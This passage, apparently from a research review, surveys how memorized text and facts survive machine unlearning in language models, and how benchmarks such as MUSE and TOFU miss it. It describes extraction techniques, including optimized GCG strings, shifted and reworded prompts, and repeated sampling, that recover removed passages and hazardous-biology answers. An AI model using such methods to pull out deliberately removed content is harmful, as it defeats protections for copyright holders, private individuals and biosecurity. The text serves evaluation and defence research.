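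Prompts can also carry information less visibly. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined Enhanced GCG, a program that searches for a string of tokens that makes an unlearned model answer questions again. In an earlier study, a 100-token string raised a model's accuracy to nearly 55% on about 1,300 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. Picking one of four answers takes two bits of information, so the correct answers amount to about 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits. Each token from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry about 15 bits, so the string could carry about 1,500, enough in principle to contain all of those correct answers.

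To test whether a string can raise scores by itself, Feng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the test questions until it overfitted, then searched for a string that worked on this model. Putting that string before the questions raised the original Llama model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. The original model had not undergone unlearning, so a higher score after such a search doesn't prove that unlearning failed. But the experiment doesn't show that the string contained facts about biology. The search used only seven questions, and the string may simply have made the model better at multiple-choice tests.

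The same arithmetic supports the results from reworded prompts. Choosing the best of 1,000 prompts requires knowing the right answer, but the choice adds at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, which is less than one token can carry. The recovered part of the blockchain string has 56 hexadecimal characters, or 224 bits, so nearly all of it must have come from the model's parameters.

### Text that a model can produce without the passage

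A model can predict some of the tokens in a passage it never trained on. Huang and colleagues examined about 2,000 tokens from passages that their treatment model had memorized. Their control model, which had not trained on those passages, also predicted about 25% of the tokens correctly. The sample included shuffled passages, so the share is probably higher for ordinary text.

A model that predicts the next token correctly a quarter of the time will usually make a mistake within a token or two. But some kinds of text are predictable for much longer, which can look like memorization. In a sample of passages that Pythia 6.9B could recite, 94% appeared at least once in every five million training examples. The model seemed to have memorized the other 6% after seeing them only once or twice. Huang and colleagues read these passages and sorted them into four types.

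| Type | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Template | 54% | Computer code that repeats a name given in the prompt |
| Variation | 21% | Bible verses that other documents print with different spacing or punctuation |
| Induction | 17% | Numbered lists |
| Composition | 8% | Medical abbreviations followed by their full names |

Checkpoints from before the model had trained on these passages could already produce them or close variants, so the model had not memorized them from one exposure. Either it had seen the text many times in slightly different forms, or it could work out the continuation from the prompt. An unlearned model's ability to continue a numbered list from a shifted prompt is therefore not evidence that unlearning failed.

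### Retrained models that still complete deleted text

A language model may still produce a text after being retrained from scratch without it. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They took the first 50 tokens of every training document and checked whether the model could produce the last 25 when given the first 25. The 1.6-billion-parameter model completed about 152,000 of these sequences. The team then deleted the completed sequences from the training data and trained new models from scratch, which still completed up to 40% of them.

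The deletion had removed only exact copies. For every surviving completion the team looked up, they found near-duplicates still in the data. One of these completions was a stock definition of dyslexia, and others were standard sentences from genealogy websites. The team also tried a much stricter filter, which deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with one of the sequences. The new model completed only about 1% of the sequences, mostly simple patterns such as counting in Roman numerals, but the filter had removed 31% of the training data.

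A model can learn a text from altered copies alone. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on up to 2,000 copies of a text of about 1,000 characters, with about half the tokens in each copy replaced at random. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters learned to complete the original text word for word, though no copy contained more than short fragments of it.

Liu and colleagues warn that unlearning alone may not prevent a model from producing a text, since even retraining, the gold standard, didn't. Cooper and colleagues reply that near-duplicates are effectively part of the training data, so completing the text is still evidence of memorization. The two positions are compatible, because a model trained without a document can still have memorized its text from other documents.

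Huang and colleagues used a blockchain string, a court notice and a Shakespeare sonnet as illustrations. All three exist in many copies, so a model retrained without one copy of each would probably still reproduce them. The recoveries show that the text remains in the unlearned models, but not that unlearning did worse than deleting a single document and retraining.

### Giving the same prompts to a control model

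Researchers can separate these explanations by giving a control model the same altered prompts and number of tries, and scoring it the same way. The control then gets the same help from the prompts and from anything predictable in the text. If the best match is 35 tokens for the unlearned model and 6 for the control, the difference is strong evidence that the unlearned model still holds information from the passage. If both match 35 tokens, the recovery is not evidence that unlearning failed.

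Huang and colleagues had control models for their memorization experiments but not for their unlearning tests. Those tests used GPT-Neo 125M, which had learned the passages during its original training, so there was no matching model trained without them. The researchers could have unlearned the passages they had inserted into Pythia and compared the result with the Pythia control.

Without a matched pair, researchers sometimes use a different model for comparison. In their study of 200 books, Cooper and colleagues tested Phi 4, which had not trained on whole copyrighted books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized much of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, but the researchers could extract only four short stretches of the book from Phi 4. These included a passage from the King James Bible and a quotation from Barack Obama's 2004 convention speech, which Phi 4 had probably learned from other sources.

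*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) criticizes a study that measured how much of various books appeared in the output when models expanded summaries into prose. It calls comparisons with a different model a weaker alternative to testing the same model on books published after its training. Testing a different model could show that the task alone didn't cause the high scores, but not how many of the matches were false positives.

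In *HUBBLE*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) released pairs of models that allow a much closer comparison. The standard model in each pair trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens of web text. The perturbed model trained on nearly the same data, with book passages, biographies and test questions inserted. Wei and colleagues randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, though some smaller sets used fewer repetition levels. They also deleted 7,540 documents that overlapped with the inserted texts.

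This design gives researchers two controls. The standard model shows how a similar model handles the same text, and the texts inserted zero times show how the perturbed model handles similar text it was not trained on.

Wei and colleagues tested unlearning on the 8-billion-parameter perturbed model trained on 500 billion tokens. They took passages from little-known books and synthetic biographies that had each appeared 256 times, and tried to make the model unlearn half of them. Ideally, the model would then perform like the standard model on that half and like the original perturbed model on everything else.

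They tested RMU, representation rerouting and SatImp, each with a range of settings. None reached the target, though SatImp came closest. All three weakened the model's memory of the texts chosen for removal, but also of the half it was supposed to keep. The team had used Wikipedia text as the retain set, so they tried again with the texts the model was supposed to keep. The overall pattern was the same, and RMU and representation rerouting did worse.

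These tests measured the probability of the book passages and whether the model could pick the correct personal details for a biography, but they did not use shifted or reworded prompts. The models and data are public, so other researchers could run such prompts on both models before and after unlearning. The result might not apply to famous texts, because the inserted passages are exact copies, while a popular song also appears in scattered quotations and near-duplicates.

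### Leaks that greedy decoding misses

A model can also retain more of a text than it recites. An 8-billion-parameter Hubble model gave a measurably higher probability to Wikipedia passages that appeared four times in its training data than to unseen passages. The recitation test showed no difference until a passage had appeared 16 times.

Hayes and colleagues proposed measuring the probability of the whole continuation instead. This probability, p_z, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model needs to process the true text only once to compute this, so it costs no more than an ordinary extraction test, but researchers need access to the token probabilities. If someone samples outputs at random according to those probabilities, it takes 1/p_z tries on average to get the exact continuation. To get it at least once with probability p, the number of tries n must satisfy

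n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − p_z)

Suppose a model gives 49 of 50 tokens a probability of 0.95 each, and the remaining token a probability of 0.3, which makes it only the second most probable choice at that point. Then

p_z = 0.95⁴⁹ × 0.3 ≈ 0.024

Greedy decoding always picks the wrong token at that position, so it never produces the passage, however often someone repeats the prompt. With random sampling, the passage appears after about 41 tries on average, and 122 tries give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

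Hayes and colleagues found a real case in Pythia 12B. The model ranked the correct token first at every position in a 50-token continuation except the 37th, where it ranked second. Greedy decoding failed to reproduce the continuation, but its probability was 16.2%, so sampling would produce it about once in six tries.

Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron from Pythia 2.8B, while sampling with a very large number of tries could extract up to 9.04%. For Pythia 12B, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. Greedy decoding can also overestimate what someone could extract in only a few attempts. With fewer than about 17 samples from the smaller model, the share of emails with at least an even chance of appearing was below the greedy rate.

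Repeated sampling, like trying a thousand altered prompts, could produce a passage by luck, so Hayes and colleagues ran a control. They prompted Pythia 2.8B with the openings of 10,000 emails from a spam collection that was not in its training data. Even with 500,000 samples per email, only 0.3% of these emails had a 90% chance of appearing, compared with 4.4% of the Enron emails.

Hayes and colleagues set no general threshold for p_z because the acceptable risk depends on the text. The common threshold of 0.001 comes from Cooper and colleagues, who chose it to avoid mistaking luck for memorization. Memorization researchers generally tolerate missed cases more readily than false alarms, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026).

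In a test of unlearning, that caution favours the developer, because every missed case counts as a success. Jha and colleagues use the same threshold to decide whether unlearning has made songs and books unextractable. A continuation whose probability falls from 0.0011 to 0.0009 no longer counts as extractable, although the average number of tries needed to produce it rises only from about 900 to 1,100.

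Researchers need to measure p_z, the probability that the model generates the whole continuation, after shifted prompts as well as the original one. Suppressing a single token can make the whole continuation improbable after the original prompt while leaving the rest easy to extract.

*Leak@k* (2025) applies repeated sampling to unlearned models and finds that they still reveal information they were supposed to have forgotten. In one example, the sensitive text begins with the token "1". Once sampling picks that token, the model assigns much higher probability to the sensitive tokens that follow. The paper also criticizes earlier work that sampled many answers but reported only the average leak per answer. If each answer has a 2% chance of revealing a secret, the average stays at 2%, but someone who asks 100 times has an 87% chance of getting it.

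### Results that depend on the type of question

Feng and colleagues argue that many unlearning tests are inconclusive, partly because changing the question format can reverse the result. With the Enhanced GCG string, an unlearned model scored 53.9% on the biology questions when the researchers took the most probable letter, A to D, as its answer, but 26.3% when it had to write the answer out. The string had made the model better at choosing letters, which is weak evidence that it could state the facts.

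Training an unlearned model further to test whether it recovers the removed facts can mislead in a similar way. Feng and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions about the invented authors in TOFU and trained Phi-1.5 on some of them. Its accuracy on the other questions rose significantly, even though the model predates TOFU. The questions must contain patterns that help a model guess, so a higher score after such training doesn't prove that an unlearned model had kept the facts.

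The choice of format can change which unlearning method seems better. In another test, Feng and colleagues searched for the shortest added text that would make a model give the right answer, and counted the attempt as a success if that text was short enough. When the model had to choose among the four letters, RMU and NPO both reduced the success rate slightly. When it had to write the answer, RMU reduced the rate for questions on biology and cybersecurity, while NPO tended to raise it above its level before unlearning.

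## Methods that withstand shifted prompts and what they damage

Huang and colleagues recovered text that three unlearning methods were meant to remove from one small model. Shifted prompts recover less text after some later methods, so the failure is partly due to the early methods. But these later methods also suppress text that nobody asked to remove, and some damage the model's other abilities.

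Newer unlearning methods can also fail when prompts shift. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) tested one of them, SimNPO, on 40 questions about TOFU's invented authors. The user first told the model two true facts about an author, then asked the question in a second message. This completely undid the unlearning.

### BalancedSubnet

Neuron pruning switches off whole neurons, each of which may help the model with many texts. A single neuron has thousands of weights, so deleting individual weights can be more precise. *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues, 2024) introduces BalancedSubnet, which deletes individual weights.

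BalancedSubnet gives each weight a mask value of 1 (keep) or 0 (delete) and trains only the mask. An earlier version, Subnet, searched for the weights that the model needs to recite the forget set, but it also deleted weights that the model needed for other text. BalancedSubnet adds a term to the training objective that penalizes deleting weights that matter for ordinary text. A mask of ones and zeros can't change in small steps, so the program keeps a continuous score for each weight, rounds it to compute the output, and updates the score as if it had not been rounded.

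Sakarvadia and colleagues tried this on passages that Pythia 6.9B could recite. They measured damage by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss on ordinary text. A perplexity of 20 means the model's average uncertainty about the next token equals that of a choice among 20 equally likely tokens.

| Method | Passages still recited | Perplexity | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 89% | 19.5 | |
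| Neuron pruning with a trained mask | 14% | 27.0 | 1 minute |
| Greedy search for weights | 1% | 34.6 | 10 hours |
| Subnet | 3% | 29.4 | 7 minutes |
| BalancedSubnet | 7% | 22.7 | 4 minutes |

BalancedSubnet left slightly more passages than the other two weight-based methods but did much less damage. These tests used only the original prompts.

### Deleting directions of low curvature

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) describes an edit that deletes the parts of a model that matter for only a few texts. The edit doesn't require a forget set.

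The edit uses curvature to find the directions that memorized passages depend on. A direction is a particular combination of changes to many weights, and its curvature measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights change that way. A memorized passage has some directions of very high curvature, because a small change along them stops the model from reciting it exactly. But different passages depend on different directions. Suppose one passage in 10,000 depends on a direction, with a curvature of 100, and the others don't depend on it at all. The average curvature of that direction is 0.01, while a direction that every text uses with a curvature of 1 has an average a hundred times higher. When directions are ranked by their average curvature over enough text, the ones that only single passages depend on are therefore at the bottom.

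Computing curvature exactly would require a number for every pair of weights, which is far too many. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) estimates it for each weight matrix W from two smaller matrices. A records how the inputs to W vary together, and G records how the gradients at its output vary together. Merullo and colleagues computed both from about 20 million tokens of training text. Let v_j be the eigenvectors of A (its main directions), with eigenvalues μ_j that give their strength, and let u_i and λ_i be the same for G. Then

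W = Σ C_ij u_i v_jᵀ, where C_ij = u_iᵀ W v_j

and the estimated curvature of each component is λ_i × μ_j. The edit keeps the components with the highest curvature until they account for 60% of the total, and sets C_ij to zero for the rest. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the team edited two of the three MLP matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25. They used 500 memorized passages to choose the layers, so the method still needs some examples of memorized text.

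The team first checked whether the ranking separates memorized text from ordinary text. At the MLP input in layer 22, the bottom half of the directions responded 23% more strongly to memorized text, and the top tenth responded 26% more strongly to ordinary text.

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, found a similar separation in image classifiers and small transformers. They trained a classifier on ordinary pictures and 500 images of random noise, whose labels it could only memorize. When they kept only the top 45 or so directions in the first layer, the classifier did nearly as well as before on ordinary pictures but got fewer than 30% of the noise images right. In the last layer, no cutoff separated the two kinds of image. Bernstein and colleagues also stress that this kind of edit reduces memorization in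 general and can't make a model forget chosen examples, such as an article that a publisher wants removed.

Merullo and colleagues also tested an edit based on singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits a matrix into components and ranks them by size instead of curvature. This edit requires no training text.

### Scores with shifted prompts

Merullo and colleagues tested OLMo 2 7B with position prompts after applying BalancedSubnet and after applying their own two edits. The table compares the average exact match lengths with those from Huang and colleagues. The full continuation was 48 tokens long for the newer methods and 50 for the early ones.

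| Method | Original prompt | Position prompts | Gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 19 | 35 | 16 | 1.8 |
| Sparse fine-tuning | 23 | 36 | 13 | 1.6 |
| Neuron pruning | 4 | 14 | 10 | 3.5 |
| BalancedSubnet | 4.6 | 9.8 | 5.2 | 2.1 |
| K-FAC | 6.6 | 13.3 | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| SVD | 6.3 | 12.8 | 6.5 | 2.0 |

Merullo and colleagues conclude that the newer methods are much less sensitive to shifted prompts, which is true if sensitivity is measured by the number of tokens gained. In relative terms, shifting the prompt still doubles the match after each of the newer edits, a larger increase than after gradient ascent or sparse fine-tuning.

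But the ratio is unfair to methods that start from a low score, because a match can't extend past the end of the continuation. A better measure is the share of the hidden text that was recovered. Gradient ascent hid 31 tokens on average, and position prompts recovered 16 of them, about half. The share was also about half for sparse fine-tuning, 22% for neuron pruning and 12% to 16% for the newer methods. By this measure, the newer methods are clearly better than the two early methods based on training. Their advantage over neuron pruning, which Merullo and colleagues leave out of their comparison, is much smaller. A shifted prompt recovered 14 tokens after pruning and 13 after the K-FAC edit.

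Even this comparison is rough, because OLMo 2 7B has 56 times as many parameters as GPT-Neo 125M and the passages were different. Merullo and colleagues don't give the number of prompts they tried per passage, and with fewer prompts the best match would tend to be shorter. They also report no results for synonym prompts.

Some of the recovered text may not depend on memorization. The published examples of memorized passages include a list of numbers that rise by ten and a series of numbered headings from a web page. A control model might continue these just as well.

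The averages also hide a difference in how the methods fail. If the team used the same web passages as in their main test, the model still recited 6% of them in full after BalancedSubnet, and these account for 2.9 of the average 4.6 matching tokens. The other passages then matched for less than two tokens on average. After the K-FAC edit, passages that were no longer recited in full still matched for about five. BalancedSubnet therefore seems to stop most recitations almost immediately but miss a few entirely, while the K-FAC edit lets through a little of many passages.

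### Nonsense, wrong sums and lost facts

The team compared the edited models on memorized text and on standard tests. "Web passages" are 48-token continuations from the training data, and "quotations" are the last eight tokens of famous historical quotations. The lower rows give the share of correct answers.

| Test | No edit | BalancedSubnet | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web passages recited | 99.9% | 6.0% | 3.4% |
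| Quotations recited | 99.9% | 60.0% | 16.1% |
| Perplexity | 19.0 | 23.6 | 22.8 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 61.0% | 44.7% |
| Trivia from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0% | 76.6% | 64.8% |
| Science questions with the key fact supplied | 88.8% | 88.4% | 89.4% |

BalancedSubnet's forget set was 500 web passages, but it also stopped the model from reciting a great deal of text from the 500 other passages used in the test. Merullo and colleagues count the surviving quotations against it because they want to reduce recitation in general. Someone who wants to remove one article would instead count the lost web passages against it, because the model should keep both those and the quotations.

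The quotations were also easier to reproduce after unlearning because they were so short. A model that gets each token right 94% of the time will complete eight tokens in about 60% of cases and 48 tokens in about 5%. Length alone could explain why BalancedSubnet seems so much weaker on quotations, but not the gap between the two methods, which were tested on the same quotations.

BalancedSubnet often produces nonsense where the original model would recite memorized text. In a random sample of ten memorized prompts, seven outputs broke down into repetitions of the word "measure", and the other three still matched the original model's output. The nonsense also appeared after some ordinary prompts. Given "The opposite of up is", the model wrote "down" and then "measure" repeatedly. Such output could also leak information by suggesting that the model had memorized the text in the prompt.

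The K-FAC edit leaves the model fluent, but some of its outputs are near copies of memorized text. Given the start of the Harry Potter sentence, the edited model wrote "Privet Drive, London, were proud to say that they". The added "London" ends the exact match almost immediately, but the model then continues with the memorized text. Also counting outputs that were at least 75% similar to the original raised the share of quotations recited from 16% to 24%.

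The edit mainly damages arithmetic and factual recall. In one problem about sheep, the edited model reproduced every step of the original model's reasoning but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Recall of common facts, such as a country's largest city, hardly declined, but accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78%. Performance on logical reasoning stayed at 95% to 106% of its original level. Merullo and colleagues suggest that arithmetic and rare facts, like memorized passages, rely on directions that few texts use. If so, careful tuning can't fully prevent the damage, because low curvature doesn't distinguish a memorized article from a rarely needed fact.

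Merullo and colleagues don't claim to have fully removed the memorized text, and they expect that further training could bring it back.

### Editing the output of single neurons

Smaller edits aimed at one passage at a time do less damage at first. In *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) change what a neuron adds to the MLP's output, instead of switching the neuron off, so that it works against the memorized token and affects other tokens as little as possible. Their main version can do this at several positions in the continuation. In principle, this should help against extended prompts, because a prompt that extends past one displaced token may still be followed by another.

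Hakimi and colleagues, however, tested only the original prompts. They used 634 passages from OLMo 7B and made up to five changes per passage. With greedy decoding, the model still closely reproduced 14.5% of the 20-token continuations. This rose to 24.5% when they counted a close match in any of 21 outputs from greedy decoding, beam search and random sampling. The ranking against REVS, an older editing method, depended on the test. REVS did slightly better with greedy decoding, where the model reproduced 12.6%, but worse over the 21 outputs, where it reproduced 32.0%.

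With up to 20 changes per passage, only 2% of the continuations remained recoverable. But the damage builds up as a developer edits more passages in the same model, and a newspaper might ask for the removal of thousands. With five changes per passage, perplexity started at 16.6 and rose by 1.3 points after 50 passages and by an average of 53 points after 100.

### Unlearning whole songs and books

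A copyright owner would typically ask a company to stop its model from reproducing a particular work. Jha and colleagues built CleanSlate, a benchmark for such requests, from 50 books and 4,616 songs in Billboard's annual charts.

They divided each work into overlapping windows, starting a new one every ten characters. Each window consists of a 100-character prompt and the 100 characters that follow it. For each of six models, they computed the probability of every continuation and counted a window as extractable if it reached the usual 0.1% threshold. They then chose 50 works with at least 5% of their windows extractable (only 38 qualified for one of the models), applied an unlearning method and counted again. A method succeeds if it eliminates extractable windows from the chosen works and preserves them in all the others. Before unlearning, Llama 3.1 8B had 599 extractable windows in the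 chosen works and 11,130 in the rest.

When Jha and colleagues gathered the forget set with a text search, SimNPO suppressed the chosen works only slightly. In another experiment, they applied SimNPO to every window of those works. The table shows the reduction in extractable windows and the change in score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Model | Chosen works | Other works | BBH score (points) |
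|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 96.2% | 85.4% | −29.4 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 100% | 97.0% | −3.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 100% | −37.6 |
| Nemotron 9B | 100% | 80.3% | −22.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 100% | 82.7% | −2.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 100% | 72.2% | −0.1 |
| Average | 99.4% | 86.3% | −15.9 |

The 99.4% is weak evidence of resistance to new prompts, because SimNPO was trained on exactly the windows that Jha and colleagues used for the test. The training covered far more prompts than one original prefix, since it included prompts starting at every tenth character. That might well protect against sliding prompts, but a proper test would need windows left out of training, or prompts with some words replaced.

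UNDIAL provides better evidence on whether suppression carries over to new prompts. Jha and colleagues gave it forget sets found by searching web text, so most of its training prompts probably differed from the test prompts. With one of these sets, UNDIAL suppressed 98.2% of the extractable windows in the chosen works across three models, compared with 10.5% for SimNPO. The suppression seems to have carried over to new prompts, but UNDIAL also suppressed 83.5% of the extractable windows in other works.

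Unlearning doesn't always damage reasoning. Training with UNDIAL on all the windows of the chosen works hardly changed average scores on six general tests in the same three models, while SimNPO reduced them by about five points. Both methods still caused damage on the other songs and books.

One likely reason is that the retain set contained only Wikipedia text, so training did not penalize the loss of other lyrics. Another, suggested by Jha and colleagues, is that different works share wording. Songs share far more stock phrases with one another than books do, and after SimNPO training on the chosen windows, the reduction in other works was 99.5% for songs and 66.9% for books.

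### Preventing memorization during training

Developers can avoid some of this damage by keeping the model from memorizing text during training, though this doesn't help with removal requests that arrive afterward. The main technique is deduplication, which removes repeated text from the training data. According to *Merlin* (2026), earlier research found that removing exact repeats reduces verbatim memorization about tenfold. For its small models, *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) removed exact copies and then documents with very similar meanings, which together made up 11.6% of the tokens.

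*Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) notes that even heavily deduplicated datasets contain near-duplicates and reworded templates. Inexact copies contribute about 80% as much to memorization as exact ones, according to research summarized in *Merlin*. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), researchers removed every exact copy of 1,000 memorized sequences and trained a 1-billion-parameter model on the remaining data. The model could still complete a significant share of the sequences, as Liu and colleagues had found with other models.

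Before training, developers may be able to identify texts a model is likely to memorize. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) describes classifiers that use features of each text, including its number of exact and near copies. The classifiers ranked a memorized text above a non-memorized one 93% to 99.9% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

Sakarvadia and colleagues tried changing the training procedure of very small language models, using three general techniques against overfitting. Two hardly reduced memorization of noisy text, and the third prevented it but left the model unable to predict ordinary text.

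The goldfish loss, introduced in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!* (2024), targets recitation more directly. It excludes a small share of tokens from the loss, so the model receives them as input but isn't trained to predict them. The preceding tokens determine which ones are excluded, so the same tokens are excluded from every exact copy of a passage. When the model recites the passage, it has to guess each excluded token, and a wrong guess can make the rest of its output diverge from the original.

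Xu and colleagues tested this on models that saw book excerpts 128 times, with the goldfish loss omitting 2% of tokens. They gave each model the first 50 tokens of an excerpt and compared its next 500 with the original, scoring identical text as 1. An ordinary 8-billion-parameter model scored above 0.95 on most excerpts, while models trained with the goldfish loss stayed below 0.4. The 8-billion-parameter goldfish model did as well as the ordinary one on general tests, and better on several. *Apertus* (2025) describes open models trained with a version of the technique.

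Sliding prompts could also be a weakness of the goldfish loss. If training omits 2% of tokens at random, about 36% of 50-token stretches contain no omitted token (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). A prompt that ends just after an omitted token supplies the token the model never learned to predict, and the model might then recite everything up to the next omitted one. Xu and colleagues' scores for the goldfish loss come from prompts at the start of each excerpt, where the model had to get past every later omitted token without help.

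## What unlearning benchmarks test and what a fuller test includes

MUSE and TOFU, two of the most widely used unlearning benchmarks, use fixed prompts, so a method can do well on them even if a shifted or reworded prompt still recovers the text. In newer tests, researchers generate many prompts for each fact, or examine the model's parameters and internal states for traces of the material it was meant to unlearn.

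### One opening per passage

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models on BBC News articles or the Harry Potter novels, then applied eight unlearning methods. To measure verbatim memorization, they gave the model the first l tokens of each passage and compared its output with the true continuation:

VerbMem = (1/N) × Σ ROUGE(f(x₁ … x_l), x_{l+1} … x_T)

Here N is the number of passages, T is the length of a passage, and f(x₁ … x_l) is the text the model generates. ROUGE-L, the version they used, finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, allowing gaps, and compares its length with the length of each text. This is less strict than the exact match length, so GPT-4's near copy of the article about giant hornets would score highly.

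MUSE includes a control model fine-tuned on the retain set but not the forget set. The table gives scores out of 100. "Retained" refers to questions about material the model should still know.

| Model | News, verbatim | News, retained | Books, verbatim | Books, retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 55.2 | 99.8 | 66.9 |
| Control | 20.8 | 55.0 | 14.3 | 74.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
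| NPO with retain-set training | 1.2 | 40.5 | 0.0 | 22.8 |
| NPO with a KL term | 26.9 | 45.4 | 17.0 | 44.6 |

The control scores well above zero, probably because almost any plausible continuation shares some words with the real one. A score far below the control's is therefore a warning sign. Gradient ascent reached zero by ruining the model. NPO with retain-set training made the forgotten news articles so improbable that they stood out from articles the model had never seen, so an outsider can tell that the developer once trained on them.

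The formula uses one opening per passage, so it would miss most of what Huang and colleagues recovered, such as the end of the Shakespeare sonnet. The average can also hide individual passages that the model still reproduces. A model that reproduced one passage in ten perfectly and scored 0 on the others would average 10, below the control's 14.3 on the books.

### One wording per question

TOFU tests facts instead of passages. Each of its 4,000 items pairs a question with a full-sentence answer, such as "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction". Researchers fine-tune a model on these pairs, make it unlearn some of them, and then ask it the same questions.

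The main measure is the truth ratio, which compares five wrong answers with a reworded version of the correct one:

R = [average of P(wrong answer | question)^(1/length)] / P(reworded correct answer | question)^(1/length)

A wrong answer uses the same sentence with the fact changed, for example to "Romance". The exponents adjust for the length of the answers, and a low ratio means the model still assigns a higher probability to the correct answer than to the wrong ones. TOFU rewords the correct answer because fine-tuning may have inflated the probability of the original phrasing, but it does not reword the question. Maini and colleagues themselves warn that a method may change a model's outputs only around one query, "creating a false promise of unlearning". Choi and colleagues later found such cases by rewording TOFU's questions.

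The final score is a p-value from the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the widest gap between two distributions, in this case the truth ratios of the unlearned model and those of a control. A high p-value counts as good forgetting, but it only means that the test detected no clear difference, and with few questions it can miss a large one. For the smallest forget set, which has 40 questions, the gap has to reach about 30 percentage points before the p-value falls to the usual threshold of 0.05. With 400 questions, a gap of 10 points is enough.

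### Which metrics are reliable

Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) combined TOFU, MUSE and a third benchmark in one software package, *OpenUnlearning*. The NeurIPS version includes 13 unlearning algorithms. In their own tests, they switched to paraphrased TOFU questions because overfitting alone may let a model do well on questions it trained on.

They also tested the metrics. First they trained 30 models on the facts in the forget set, presented in varied formats, and 30 on similar data without those facts. A good metric should give the first group higher scores. In the table, 1 means the metric always does this, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance.

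Next they took about 400 models that had undergone unlearning and tried two ways of bringing the facts back. One was quantization, which rounds a model's parameters to save memory. The other was relearning, in which they trained the model on the forget set again. They gave a control the same training and computed

r = (control's gain) / (unlearned model's gain)

with a maximum of 1. If the unlearned model gains twice as much as the control, r is 0.5, which suggests that it had kept something the metric failed to register.

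| Metric | Separates the two groups | Holds up after quantization | Holds up after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Exact memorization | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Probability of a reworded answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 |

Extraction strength did best overall. For an answer of T tokens it is

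ES = 1 − k/T

where k is the smallest number of answer tokens that the prompt must supply before greedy decoding produces all the rest. This amounts to trying extended prompts of every length. If unlearning displaces only the fifth of 50 tokens, extraction strength is 0.9, which correctly indicates that most of the text is still there. But if the displaced token is the 30th, it falls to 0.4, and if it is the last, it falls to 0. Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, point out this last case and treat the measure as a lower bound on memorization.

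Exact memorization is the share of tokens the model predicts correctly when given the true text before each one. It doesn't share the other metric's problem with late errors, and it would have shown that Huang and colleagues' pruned models still predicted most of each passage. Without any new prompts, either metric can therefore reveal text that an extended prompt would recover. To detect text that comes back only when someone rewords the prefix, researchers also need to compute the metric on reworded prefixes.

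Dorna and colleagues also ranked eight unlearning methods. SimNPO came first, just ahead of RMU, but they warn that other ways of combining the metrics can produce very different rankings.

### The worst answer to any paraphrase

*Unlearning That Lasts* addresses the problem of fixed wording by testing several paraphrases of each question and keeping the worst result. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) justifies this by the aim of the test, which is to find out whether any of the information is still in the model. Yüce and colleagues adapted the approach. They put each paraphrase to the model twice, once alone and once after some question-and-answer pairs from the retain set, and had GPT-5.4-mini grade the answers from 0 to 1. The score for a fact is

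J = max over i of max(grade for paraphrase i alone, grade for paraphrase i after the examples)

so a single good answer is enough to count the fact as remembered. For the retain set they used the average over paraphrases, since a model can reasonably answer some wordings less well than others.

The new worst-case score changes how some methods compare. Yüce and colleagues tested two methods on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, using 400 TOFU questions. Their own method, ATWU, learns which tokens in the forget set carry the facts, while an older one, FUNDIAL, targets nouns. The worst-case score fell by 84% with ATWU but only 41% with FUNDIAL, even though extraction strength on the forget set fell by similar amounts, from 0.706 to 0.035 with ATWU and to 0.047 with FUNDIAL.

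Lucky guesses can also raise a score that takes the maximum over many answers, particularly when the answer is something like a genre or a nationality. Yüce and colleagues measure the reduction from the original model's score and don't compare it with a control's, so part of the score that remains after FUNDIAL could come from guessing. Guessing can't explain the gap between the two methods, because both were tested the same way.

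### Questions built from what the model knew

Paraphrases all ask the same thing. Someone who wants a fact can also approach it indirectly. Shah, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unlearning Mirage*, developed a way to generate indirect questions automatically. (Two of the team, Jing Huang and Diyi Yang, also worked on the stress tests with shifted and reworded prompts.)

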